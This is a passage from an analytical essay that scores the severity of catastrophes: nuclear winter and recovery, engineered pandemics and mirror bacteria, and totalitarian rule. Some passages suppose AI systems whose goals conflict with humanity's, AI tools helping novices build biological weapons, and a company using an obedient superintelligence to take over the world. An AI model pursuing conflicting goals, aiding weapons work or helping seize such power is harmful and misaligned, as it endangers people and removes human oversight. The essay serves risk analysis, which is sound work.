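5. Other outcomes leave no survivors or no way to recover, and a permanent loss is worse than a temporary one.

If a war killed 5 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive, the number left would be

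8.2 billion − 5 billion = 3.2 billion,

which was the world's population in about 1963. The worst projection is harsher than this when scaled to the present population, because about 80% of people run out of food. About 1.7 billion would survive, roughly as many as were alive in the first decade of the twentieth century. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8.2 billion in about 95 years from the higher figure and about 160 years from the lower one.

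The comparison with 1963 is too favourable in one respect, because survivors of a nuclear war might have few of the working ports, power stations and fertilizer factories that people had then. The survivors would also be concentrated in places where crops still grew, such as Australia, rather than spread across the world.

The last step of the argument is partly a moral claim. 80,000 Hours credits the philosopher Derek Parfit with the view that human extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the death of even 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who gives no weight to people who might live later could still rank extinction above a war with 5 billion deaths, but only because extinction kills more people, and would have little reason to rate the two three points apart.

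### Survival after a collapse

Luisa Rodriguez examines whether survivors would die out in the most detail, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*. She defines collapse as the failure, for more than six months, of nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and government. For each of three cases, she asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

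| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, and severe climate change such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage, a harsher winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

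The worst projection of nuclear war leaves about twice as many people as the 90% case. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people remain. She estimates that humanity would need 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, to repopulate the Earth without losing too much genetic diversity. Even a smaller group might recover. About 10 million Ashkenazi Jews living today descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

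Her argument relies heavily on survivors being scattered. Suppose that 8 million people remain, in *n* separate groups, and that each group has a probability *p* of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the probability that all of them die out is *p*^*n*. With a 99% chance of failure for each group, the results are:

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
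|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.99^80, or about 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 0.99^8, or about 92% |

Rodriguez finds the last two rows implausible because they imply that 100,000 or 1 million people would almost certainly die out. But she acknowledges that the first row depends on the groups failing independently. If there were also a 1% chance of a single cause killing every group, such as a disease that spread among them, the chance of extinction would be at least 1%. That is about thirty times the figure in the first row, and most of the risk would come from the shared cause.

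Food stocks would give survivors some time to adapt. In the 50% case, Rodriguez expects leftover goods to keep a shrinking number of people alive for one to ten years while they learn to farm, hunt and gather. Xia and colleagues assume that people eat all stored food in the first year. This need not conflict with Rodriguez's estimate, because the same stocks last longer when fewer people eat them. In a nuclear winter, survivors would also have to find food that doesn't depend on warmth and regular rain, such as fish, for up to a decade.

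People lived without industry for nearly all of human history, in many climates. However, the members of the Franklin Expedition starved in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt there, though Inuit communities had lived in the region for millennia. Rodriguez replies that 1 to 2 billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. In the 50% case, she thinks at least a tenth of these farmers would still have what they needed.

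Her conclusion about extinction is more reassuring than her estimates of how many would live. If critical systems did fail worldwide in the 50% case, she expects several tens of millions of the 4 billion people who lived through the original disaster to survive indefinitely. In the 90% case, her best guess runs from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions. Many of the 3.2 billion survivors in the subtraction above could therefore die later. Their survival would depend on whether industry and government kept working somewhere.

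Experts disagree about whether mass death would make civilization collapse. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization (*The Knowledge*), and several academics in a Princeton research group on systemic risk think it probably would if half of humanity died, or even fewer. They point to efficient but fragile supply chains. Most of the experts Rodriguez interviewed thought it exceedingly unlikely that every critical system would fail everywhere in her mildest case, but that case involves no war and no damage to infrastructure or the climate.

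Rodriguez calls her work a first step. She reports spending 5 to 10 hours researching the section on surviving without food, water and power systems, using popular books, newspapers and interviews. Her finding that extinction is unlikely seems sound even if her assumptions are far off, because the worst projection of nuclear war leaves about 20,000 times as many people as the 80,000 at which she thinks extinction might become more likely than not. But she sets aside permanent stagnation, lasting dystopia and a second catastrophe, so her work supports the claim that people would survive but doesn't settle whether they would recover.

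### Rebuilding industry and science

The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic than many writers about recovery. *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a video by A Happier World based on a chapter of his book *What We Owe the Future*, considers a disaster that leaves 80 million people alive, about as many as lived in 2500 BC. Unlike people at that time, the survivors would have libraries, buildings and machines to take apart and copy, and some of them would probably be engineers or chemists. The video concludes that they would rebuild industrial society, although it might take centuries.

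Past disasters give some support to this view. The Black Death killed between a quarter and half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took two centuries to recover, but technology and the economy kept developing. The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima and destroyed or damaged 90% of the buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and some trains were running, and within a decade the city had regained its former population. But Rome, after its decline in the fifth century, did not pass its earlier peak population until the 1930s.

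None of these cases closely resembles a nuclear winter. Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan and the wider world, but after a global collapse there might be no outside help. The Black Death is nearer in scale. The video puts its toll at a tenth of the world's population, whereas GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) gives a range of 17% to 45%. In that article, Nick Beckstead points out that the plague came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it had less progress to interrupt. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the world wars came later, but each killed no more than about 5% of humanity.

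Beckstead thinks that recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he calls the chance of failure highly uncertain because nobody fully understands why the Industrial Revolution happened. The historians he interviewed disagreed. David Christian thought it almost inevitable that a species that can pass on large amounts of knowledge would eventually learn to use fossil fuels, and noted that four regions of the world with little contact had developed along similar lines, at different speeds. Joel Mokyr argued that industry required an unusual scientific culture, in which people ran experiments, questioned authority, looked for laws of nature and put their discoveries to practical use. Without it, he said, no other country would ever have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors.

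If Christian is right, survivors would probably industrialize again even if they lost most of their books, though Mokyr's argument implies that saving the books may not be enough. Beckstead lists what continued progress might need: scientists with skills that no textbook fully conveys, students who can learn from them, inventors who can apply the results, and institutions to support them all. He worries about a disaster that hits hardest in the few regions strong in innovative science. This could happen in a nuclear war, since the United States, Russia and China would lose about 99% of their food supply in the worst projection. Scientists in Australia or South America might keep research going, but many fields would lose most of the people who know how to do it.

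Fuel is a more concrete obstacle, because earlier societies industrialized by burning easily reached coal, and miners have already removed much of it. According to the video, a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialize without accessible coal, and survivors might struggle at first to make modern equipment for renewable energy. Beckstead adds that during a long period without scientific progress, civilization could use up the remaining fossil fuels before finding a replacement.

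The fuel problem is serious only if the collapse is nearly complete. If some countries kept their power stations, mines and refineries running, they would not have to industrialize again from scratch. Even if none did, survivors could take refined metal from ruined cities, which would save much of the fuel that smelting requires. Fuel depletion therefore seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it, although nobody has tested whether a society could industrialize using scrap metal, wood and water power.

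The scale reserves its top level for permanent loss, so a war from which the world slowly recovers ranks below it. If the world took as long to recover as Rome did, about fifty generations would live in the aftermath. This is a reason for a high score even if every later generation prospered.

### Further wars and worse values

Toby Ord thinks an unrecoverable collapse after a nuclear winter is unlikely, partly because of places such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia. In *The Precipice*, he says that few countries would be likely to attack New Zealand directly, that the sea would moderate the cold there, and that it is "hard to see" why the country would not keep most of its technology and institutions.

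*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand*, written in 2020 as a quick response to the book, accepts that New Zealand would probably avoid a direct attack and extreme crop losses. But it gives several ways the country might still collapse, immediately or decades later. Trade could end suddenly. A huge number of people, perhaps more than a billion, might try to reach the islands. Panicking governments or starving populations elsewhere could take further military action, and the shock of the war could transform New Zealand's politics.

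A ruined world would lack the ships and fuel to carry a billion people across the ocean, but even a small fraction of that number would exceed New Zealand's present population of about 5 million. The more general objection is that a country can have enough food and still lose its institutions. Ord's argument is stronger if it does not depend on New Zealand alone, since several Southern Hemisphere countries would be far from the fighting and their failures would be only partly connected.

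A war would not use up every weapon, so further wars are also possible. Even the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled would leave about 5,300 warheads in the world's military stockpiles, less any that the fighting destroyed. Beckstead describes a "risky stall", in which science stops advancing but existing weapons remain in use, and some later catastrophe kills the weakened population. Unlike the repeated collapse that Bostrom considered, this would take only one more disaster.

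The worry about values is harder to answer. According to the response to Ord, technological and economic recovery is more likely than not, but the recovery of morals and political systems is much less certain. Nobody knows whether democracy, the abolition of slavery and wider concern for others were bound to arise, or whether they would return after an upheaval of this size. In a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, says he thinks unrecoverable collapse and extinction after a collapse are both possible but unlikely. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Beckstead fears that an authoritarian regime might take hold during a stall and later use advanced technology to make its rule permanent.

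The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* suggests that a catastrophe's effect on people's ability to compromise later might matter more than the immediate harm or the small chance of extinction. For example, people who survived a famine caused by foreign powers might well be less willing to trust other countries.

A war could therefore lead to what Bostrom calls a flawed realization, an advanced future that wastes most of what was possible. But the flaw would have to be permanent to count, and bad values have often changed. The survivors might also learn from the war and build better institutions. There is too little evidence to estimate how likely either result is. The possibility of permanently worse values is a good reason to doubt that a nuclear war would be harmless in the long run even if civilization recovered, but it does not show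 that most nuclear wars would cause them.

### Ord's estimate and the chance of error

Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war this century at about 1 in 1,000. The estimate includes the chance that no such war happens, so it is not a measure of severity. To find the chance of existential catastrophe *given* a war, divide it by the probability of the war. If there is a 10% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, the result is

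0.1% ÷ 10% = 1%.

If the chance of war were 2%, this figure would be 5%, and if it were 50%, the figure would be 0.2%. Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that a collapse of civilization would have a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, ten times the 1% above. Both estimates are judgements. If Martin's scale measured the chance of existential catastrophe in equal steps, his score of 7 would mean 70%, far above even the higher estimate. His 7 makes more sense as a rating of the total harm, including billions of deaths from which humanity would probably recover.

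Some experts rule out an existential catastrophe. James Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, writes that nuclear war is clearly a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one. He also says that its consequences are highly uncertain. For example, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion might cause minor electrical problems or bring down the whole power grid. Both claims can be true only if every plausible outcome of a nuclear war leaves enough people to recover. We may be able to rule out extinction, but it is harder to rule out permanent collapse.

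Bostrom's warning that a low estimate may rest on a flawed analysis applies to the 1% figure too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the analysis is sound, and that the chance of permanent loss would be 20% if it is flawed. The overall chance is then

(0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.9%,

and more than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility of error. An error of this kind does not matter to a rater whose scenario specifies that humanity recovers. It does matter if the scenario specifies only the war, because the rater then has to include the chance that recovery fails. Errors can also run in the other direction: if less soot reaches the stratosphere than Xia and colleagues assume, far more people survive than in the worst projection.

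Beckstead uses similar reasoning to argue that people who care mainly about the long-term future should not concentrate only on disasters that could kill everyone. Suppose a devastating nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century, and humanity would have a 1% chance of never recovering from it. The chance of collapse without recovery is then 0.1%. If the chance of a nuclear war directly causing extinction is 0.01%, collapse without recovery is ten times as likely. He judges that for nearly every type of disaster except AI, the total risk to humanity's future from events that kill hundreds of millions of people is at least roughly as large as the risk from extinction events. A typical nuclear war can therefore rank below the top of a severity scale and still account for a large share of the risk of reaching the top.

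### War as a risk factor

A war can also lead to permanent loss by making other disasters more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one. Their example is a war between great powers. Such a war might push governments to use weapons of mass destruction or to fund the development of worse ones, and some of the danger could remain after the fighting ends.

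This indirect effect could be larger than the direct one. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) cites Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI whose goals conflict with humanity's will cause an existential catastrophe this century. McAleese also argues that war could increase the danger from AI. If a nuclear war raised that chance from 10% to 12%, the increase of two percentage points would be twice the 1% chance of permanent loss calculated above from Ord's figure for nuclear war.

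A very destructive war might delay advanced AI by many years, because it would wreck chip factories and power supplies. McAleese estimates that each extra year of AI safety research would reduce the danger from AI by roughly one percentage point. A ten-year delay would then reduce it by about ten points, but only if the research continued. After a war that killed billions, it probably would not. A smaller war that spared the chip factories and convinced governments that they had to win an AI race seems more likely to raise the risk from AI. A war's effect on other dangers may therefore not be proportional to its death toll.

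This makes risk factors hard to include in a severity score, because the same AI catastrophe could count towards the severity of the war that made it more likely and also have its own entry. A rater can avoid counting it twice by scoring the war for its own effects, including failed recovery, and recording separately how much it raises other risks. Martin did not separate these in his score of 7, since his reasons include the spread of nuclear weapons after the war and the loss of norms against using them.

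### Worse wars and worse outcomes

The claim that nuclear war is not the worst case can mean that future weapons could make a worse war possible, or that some outcomes are worse than anything a war could cause.

Martin's two war scores concern weapons. He says that a thousandfold increase in the yield of nuclear warheads, from megatons to gigatons, would probably do little to raise tensions but would make any nuclear war more dangerous to humanity's survival. He also mentions the possibility of pure fusion weapons, which would need no enriched uranium or plutonium. Factories could produce them like ordinary weapons, and existing controls on nuclear materials would not stop them.

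There is reason to doubt that governments would use the worst of these weapons. Martin notes that a disease that might kill everyone, including the attacker's own population, has little military value. But he also points out that the Soviet Union maintained a large biological weapons programme for years even though its military use was uncertain. His assumption that governments might build such weapons is therefore easier to accept than his assumption that they would use them.

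Whether some outcomes are worse than any war depends more on the rater's values than on weapons. A war that killed everyone would reach the top of the scale unless the rater considers a future of endless, extreme suffering worse than extinction. Martin allows for such futures in "Hell on Earth", yet he scores that scenario 8, one point below "The 60 Second War", probably because he thinks the ideologies in the story might not last. His scores therefore support the claim that worse wars are possible more clearly than the claim that some outcomes are worse than any war.

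A treaty that stopped countries from building gigaton warheads would limit how much harm a future war could do, but the worst case overall would still be possible, because a dictatorship could become permanent without such weapons.

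## Pandemics: why an engineered one may score higher than a nuclear war

"21st Century Visigoths" ends with a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity within months. With today's population, that would mean more than 4.1 billion deaths. The worst projection of nuclear war is deadlier, at 5 billion or more, yet Martin gives "Visigoths" a severity score of 8 and "Catalytic Conflict" a 7. Judging by Martin's reasons, the extra point comes mostly from what could happen after the pandemic.

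In the story, AI makes drones, cyberattacks and biological weapons cheap, and governments cannot stop the tools from spreading. Persuasion software helps terrorist groups recruit the skilled people they have usually lacked. Police raid secret laboratories, but eventually a small, poorly funded cell releases an engineered virus, one that people have altered or created. The cell wants to weaken the United States and its allies, but it is careless and the virus spreads everywhere. Many governments collapse, and a great many people still have the means to make such weapons.

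### The reasons for an 8

Martin gives the high score mainly because attacks can recur. The first one might cause enough disruption to ruin any chance of building defences or stopping the weapons from spreading. Anyone trying to rebuild would then face the same cheap weapons. Martin compares this to Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which some technology makes civilization very easy to devastate.

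Repeatability belongs in a severity rating because it affects whether a loss becomes permanent. If the surviving population grew by 1% a year, it would take about 70 years to double. Attacks that each killed half of humanity would therefore prevent recovery if they came more often than once every 70 years on average. With a 1% chance of an attack each year, the chance of getting through 70 years without one is

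0.99^70 ≈ 49%.

With a 0.1% chance each year, it is about 93%.

A nuclear war could also recur, since thousands of warheads would remain. But only a few governments own them, and making more requires enriched uranium or plutonium. In "Visigoths", small groups can make the weapons themselves. In Martin's summary, millions of people have the technology, but in the story the number is "many billions", which would be nearly every survivor.

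One difficulty with this argument is that a collapse would also deprive terrorists of what they need. Even cheap biological weapons require electricity, laboratory supplies and, in this scenario, computers that can run AI models. The danger might then fade while people were poor and return as they rebuilt, like the cycle of repeated collapse that Bostrom considered. Survivors would also have a strong reason to develop defences before they restored the dangerous technology. Recurrence justifies a very high score only if defences never catch up with the weapons, an assumption Martin finds debatable. He thinks governments could probably detect dangerous uses of AI, and that shelters and emergency services could help people recover from attacks.

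His main reasons for not scoring the scenario higher are that few people want everyone dead and that most of the weapons he describes are unlikely to cause extinction in a single attack by a group with few resources. The worst outcomes would probably require weapons that work on a large scale, many groups that have them, and coordinated attacks.

The point about motive is less reassuring than it sounds, because the cell in the story doesn't want a worldwide pandemic either, and carelessness is enough to kill billions. The point is more reassuring about extinction, because a virus that escaped control might never reach the most isolated survivors, and someone would probably have to kill them deliberately.

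### Spread without a stockpile

In a nuclear war, each explosion uses up a warhead, so the size of the arsenals limits the attack. A disease has no such limit, because each infected person can infect others. If each infects two, the number of new cases doubles with every round of infection and would in principle reach 2^33, or 8.6 billion, after 33 rounds. One release could therefore start a worldwide disaster, which one warhead almost certainly could not.

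Real epidemics slow down long before that, because they run out of people to infect. Suppose each case would infect *R* others if nobody were immune. When a share *s* of the population can still catch the disease, each case infects about *R* × *s* others, and the epidemic shrinks once this falls below 1. That happens when the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/*R*, which is 50% if *R* is 2 and 67% if *R* is 3. Isolation also slows the disease, by reducing the number of people each case meets.

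Countermeasures can make a large difference in a pandemic, including vaccines, which could not stop a nuclear winter. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher Thorstad (2023) reports that measures other than drugs and vaccines may have reduced COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. He also describes COVID-19 as the first global pandemic that people ended with a vaccine developed while it was under way.

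A pandemic's toll is the share of people infected multiplied by the share of the infected who die. A disease that infected 70% of humanity would have to kill 71% of those infected to kill half of everyone alive. COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected. "Visigoths" therefore requires a disease that spreads almost everywhere despite countermeasures and kills most of the people who catch it.

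Recovery should also be easier after a pandemic than after a nuclear winter that killed as many people, because disease does not burn cities or darken the sky. A pandemic that killed half of humanity might resemble Rodriguez's mildest case of collapse, in which buildings and farmland remain usable. But a disease can reach distant countries that a war would spare, unless they close their borders in time. If further attacks were impossible, a rater would have good reason to put the "Visigoths" pandemic below the worst nuclear war.

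### What past pandemics killed

No pandemic on record has killed half of the world's population, although some regions have lost that many people.

| Pandemic | Deaths as a share of world population | Same share of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | 10–45% | 0.8–3.7 billion |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 3–6% | 250–490 million |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | 0.2% | 16 million |

The range for the Black Death is wide because medieval population records are poor. The COVID-19 row uses the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without a pandemic. This is nearly three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments reported for those years, partly because many people died of COVID-19 without being tested and others died because they could not get treatment for other illnesses.

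These tolls vary more than a hundredfold, so "a pandemic" is as vague a scenario as "a nuclear war". The Black Death killed at least 50 times as large a share of the population as COVID-19 did.

In passages that Thorstad quotes, Ord argues that humanity would probably get through a worldwide death rate of 25% to 50%, because the regions that lost that many people to the great plagues recovered. This is reasonable evidence against extinction but weaker evidence about collapse. Most medieval people lived close to the farms that fed them, while a modern city depends on power stations, ports and suppliers that might fail together if half their workers died.

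### Why history limits one risk and not the other

Humanity's long survival is the best evidence that natural pandemics are unlikely to cause extinction. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes Ord's version of the argument, which is that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, and would almost certainly have died out by now if the risk from nature were 1% per century. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving this long is (1 − *r*)^2000.

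| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 540 million |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |

Humanity's survival practically rules out a risk of 1% and makes 0.1% look too high, but it does not show which of the lower figures is right. Ord also considers how long similar species have lasted, and concludes that a natural extinction risk above 0.1% per century is incompatible with the evidence. Our own survival is a biased sample because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if humanity had died out, but people can observe the extinction of other mammals. Thorstad says that disease is the confirmed cause of only one such extinction, that of a rat on remote Christmas Island.

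People now live closer together and travel further than they did in most of those centuries, which helps diseases spread, but they also have modern medicine and public health. Ord does not know whether the risk has risen or fallen overall. He points out that if it used to be below 1 in 2,000, it would have to be at least 20 times higher now to reach 1%, which he thinks is unlikely.

The argument is much weaker for collapse than for extinction. Cities and states have existed for only about 50 of the 2,000 centuries. If the risk of a pandemic permanently destroying civilization had been 1% in each of those 50, civilization would still have had a 61% chance of avoiding this until now. This matters because Ord thinks most of the remaining existential risk from natural pandemics comes from permanent collapse.

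The historical record for engineered pandemics is even shorter, because scientists have been able to alter the genes of microbes for only about half a century. The chance of getting through 50 years without an existential catastrophe would be about 98% if the risk were 1 in 30 per century, and above 99.99% if it were 1 in 10,000. These chances are so close that half a century without a catastrophe does little to show which risk estimate is closer to the truth.

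### Ord's two estimates and their critics

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as high. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, engineered pandemics account for roughly three of the seventeen percentage points of existential risk that Ord assigns to the century.

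Like Ord's figure for nuclear war, these estimates depend partly on how likely the event is. Suppose there is a one in three chance of an engineered pandemic large enough to count as a global catastrophe. On Ord's figure, the chance that such a pandemic would become an existential catastrophe is then

(1/30) ÷ (1/3) = 10%.

Ord's figures support a higher severity score for engineered pandemics than for nuclear war, unless the pandemics are far more likely to happen. If each had about a one in three chance of happening, his estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war would mean that a full-scale war had only a 0.3% chance of causing one.

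*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are neither completely objective nor precise, and are meant to show the right order of magnitude. The gap between his estimates for engineered and natural pandemics could remain even if both were far off. If the true engineered risk were ten times lower than he estimates and the true natural risk ten times higher, the engineered risk would still be about three times the natural one.

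Thorstad argues that Ord doesn't properly support either estimate. He says Ord shows that the risk from natural pandemics is low but gives no positive reason to put it at 1 in 10,000 rather than far lower. Thorstad doubts that 10,000 repetitions of COVID-19 would produce even one existential catastrophe. A commenter on the article replied that the right comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might be far deadlier. The commenter is right, though nobody knows how many of those pandemics would be far deadlier than COVID-19.

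On engineered pandemics, Thorstad's objections mostly concern the gap between known dangers and the end of civilization:

- The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists in its secret biological weapons programme, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes thinks it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.
- The US government commissioned a thousand-page assessment of laboratory research that can make pathogens more dangerous. Its largest modelled toll was 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity, and it did not mention existential risk.
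- Ord cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 22 people with chemical weapons and failed to make one from anthrax, as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says that it did not.
- Researchers who studied the risks of synthetic biology expect a terrorist attack to use an imperfect pathogen and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest.

These are good reasons to doubt that Ord's evidence supports a figure as high as 1 in 30, but they do not establish a particular lower figure. The US assessment concerned research laboratories, not attackers trying to cause harm, and the Soviet programme used the biology of its time. Another commenter made a similar point about amateur biology, which may be much more dangerous in 2085 than it was in 2023. Nobody can have direct evidence yet about the tools of 2085, so both sides have to extrapolate.

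Critics can also reach a very low estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that extinction requires, but this can understate the risk. Five steps with a 20% chance each give 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. That result is too low if one step makes the next more likely, as when a group that can make a dangerous pathogen is also better able to spread it. It also leaves out collapse without recovery, which Ord's estimate includes and which requires fewer deaths than extinction.

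If the true risk were a hundred times lower than Ord's 1 in 30, the 10% in the calculation above would fall to 0.1%, below the figure for nuclear war. Whether an engineered pandemic ranks above a nuclear war in its chance of becoming existential therefore depends on an estimate that Ord and Thorstad have not settled.

### AI help for novices

Ord's main worry about the future is that as more people become able to use a technique, the chance rises that one of them wants to do harm. Suppose that each person able to cause a pandemic has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the chance that at least one tries is about 0.1% a year. With a million, it is 63%. The number of deaths from a single release is the same in both cases.

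Evidence on whether AI helps novices therefore affects the plausibility rating. If an experiment found that twice as many untrained people could complete a laboratory task with an AI assistant as without one, a rater might raise their estimate of the probability of an attack, but the result would not show how many people an attack would kill or whether the survivors would recover. Martin also treats access under plausibility. He expects AI tools for persuasion and biological terrorism to become easier to obtain, but gives the scenario only a 5. He found no weapon that was easy to spread, capable of a global catastrophe and free of bottlenecks in the supply of materials.

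"Visigoths" already assumes wide access, so its severity score should already account for the repeated attacks that such access makes more likely. Evidence that AI helps novices makes this scenario more likely, and a rater who also raised the severity score would count that evidence twice. If a scenario is described only as "an engineered pandemic", a rater can avoid this problem by scoring a single attack and a series of attacks separately. The evidence then changes the probability of each but not its severity score.

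AI could raise the worst-case projection itself if it helped leading experts make a more harmful weapon than they could make without it.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which might deserve a higher severity score than the virus in "Visigoths". Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which differ like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, and one could not evolve naturally from existing life.

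Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also have little effect on it. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of them had been skeptical of the risk at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They concluded that nobody should create them without compelling evidence that it would be safe.

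Mirror bacteria could spread by themselves, like an epidemic, and could destroy food supplies, like a nuclear winter, because they might infect crops and livestock. If the bacteria lived in soil and water, isolation would offer less protection than it does against a human disease. Infections could also recur without another attack. Adamala and colleagues think new antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

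If the worst of these possibilities came true, a score of 9 or 10 would be reasonable. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organization RAND, write that even pandemics and widespread conflict do not compare with the potential effects of mirror life. But a mirror bacterium might turn out to be feeble. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that it would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients found in nature.

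Scientists discussed these uncertainties at a workshop in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one speaker's view that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking. It also records open questions about how immune systems would react and whether the organisms could survive outdoors. The proceedings report individual opinions, not a consensus. The severity rating needs a wide range, from a contained infection to damage across much of the living world.

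Researchers have agreed on restraint faster than they have agreed on the biology of mirror life. Two people who helped write the 2024 warning reported in Think Global Health that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. It said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two writers knew of no scientists who were still trying to make it, and thought it could become possible in 10 to 30 years.

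Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that turning this restraint into rules has been harder. According to ECOticias, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called in March 2026 for a global forum to work out rules and limits. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs and cannot reproduce, so Adamala and colleagues want most research on them to continue. Regulators would have to decide when that research comes too close to creating a living mirror cell.

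Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and work openly with China and other scientific powers. They argue against waiting for a warning, because there are few reliable early signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

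## Totalitarian rule: scoring a harm that lies in its duration

Nuclear wars and pandemics do much of their harm by killing people, so the death toll is a rough guide to how bad they are. It is a poor guide to totalitarian rule, because most people under such a regime survive. The harm depends on how they live, how many of them there are and how long the regime lasts.

The economist Bryan Caplan estimates in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, in countries including Russia, Germany and China. But he argues that the rulers needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A future regime with better surveillance and propaganda might get the same obedience with few killings, and could then rank below COVID-19 on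 a scale of deaths.

### Why the scores differ

Martin gives his five totalitarian scenarios severity scores between 4 and 6. He thinks a regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it conquered the world, resisted outside change, persisted, and made its citizens' lives miserable. His reasons for the individual scores also concern a regime's permanence, its reach and the cruelty of its rulers' values.

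| Scenario | Severity | Permanence | Reach | Rulers' values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2084 | 6 | Possible, with AI surveillance and longer-lived leaders | Worldwide dominance, perhaps without ruling everyone | Unclear, possibly extreme |
| Silent Strings | 5 | Generations, but perhaps not for ever | Worldwide but uneven | Anything from militarism to stability and growth |
| Freedom in Security | 4 | Hard to predict without outside checks | An alliance of democracies | Began with a wish for safety |
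| Let Them Eat Cake | 4 | Possible | Much of the world | Indifference, with no ideology to enforce |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | 4 | Long-lasting, with a slim chance of change | The whole world | Wants humanity to survive, but may not value liberty |

"2084" scores highest, although Martin is unsure how total or corrupt the regime would be. Its rulers win by force, so they can impose values that nobody else would choose. The ideology in "Silent Strings" spreads through trade and persuasion, which he thinks would make people less likely to accept truly abhorrent values. He also expects some diversity to survive between countries and in private beliefs.

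The regimes that score 4 have milder aims. The democracies in "Freedom in Security" want to stop terrorists and dangerous AI. The elite in "Let Them Eat Cake" has no ideological reason to repress anyone. Some governments there still send autonomous weapons against protesters, and the poor have no leverage over rulers with automated armies. In "Authoritarian Pivotal Act", the company probably values human survival and is competent enough to take over without much bloodshed.

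That last score is the hardest to defend. The company rules everyone, has no rivals and controls a superintelligence that obeys it. Martin describes this as a single group with the power to lock in anything it likes. The scenario still scores two points less than "2084", so the rulers' motives seem to have counted for more than their chance of staying in power.

### When a regime becomes as bad as a war

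An illustrative sum can put deaths and bad lives into the same unit, a year of life at ordinary quality. Suppose that a war kills 5 billion people, each of whom would have lived another 40 years. The loss is

5 billion × 40 = 200 billion years.

Suppose also that a regime lowers the welfare of 8 billion people by 30%, so that a year under it is worth 70% of an ordinary year. For each year it lasts, the loss is

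8 billion × 0.3 = 2.4 billion years.

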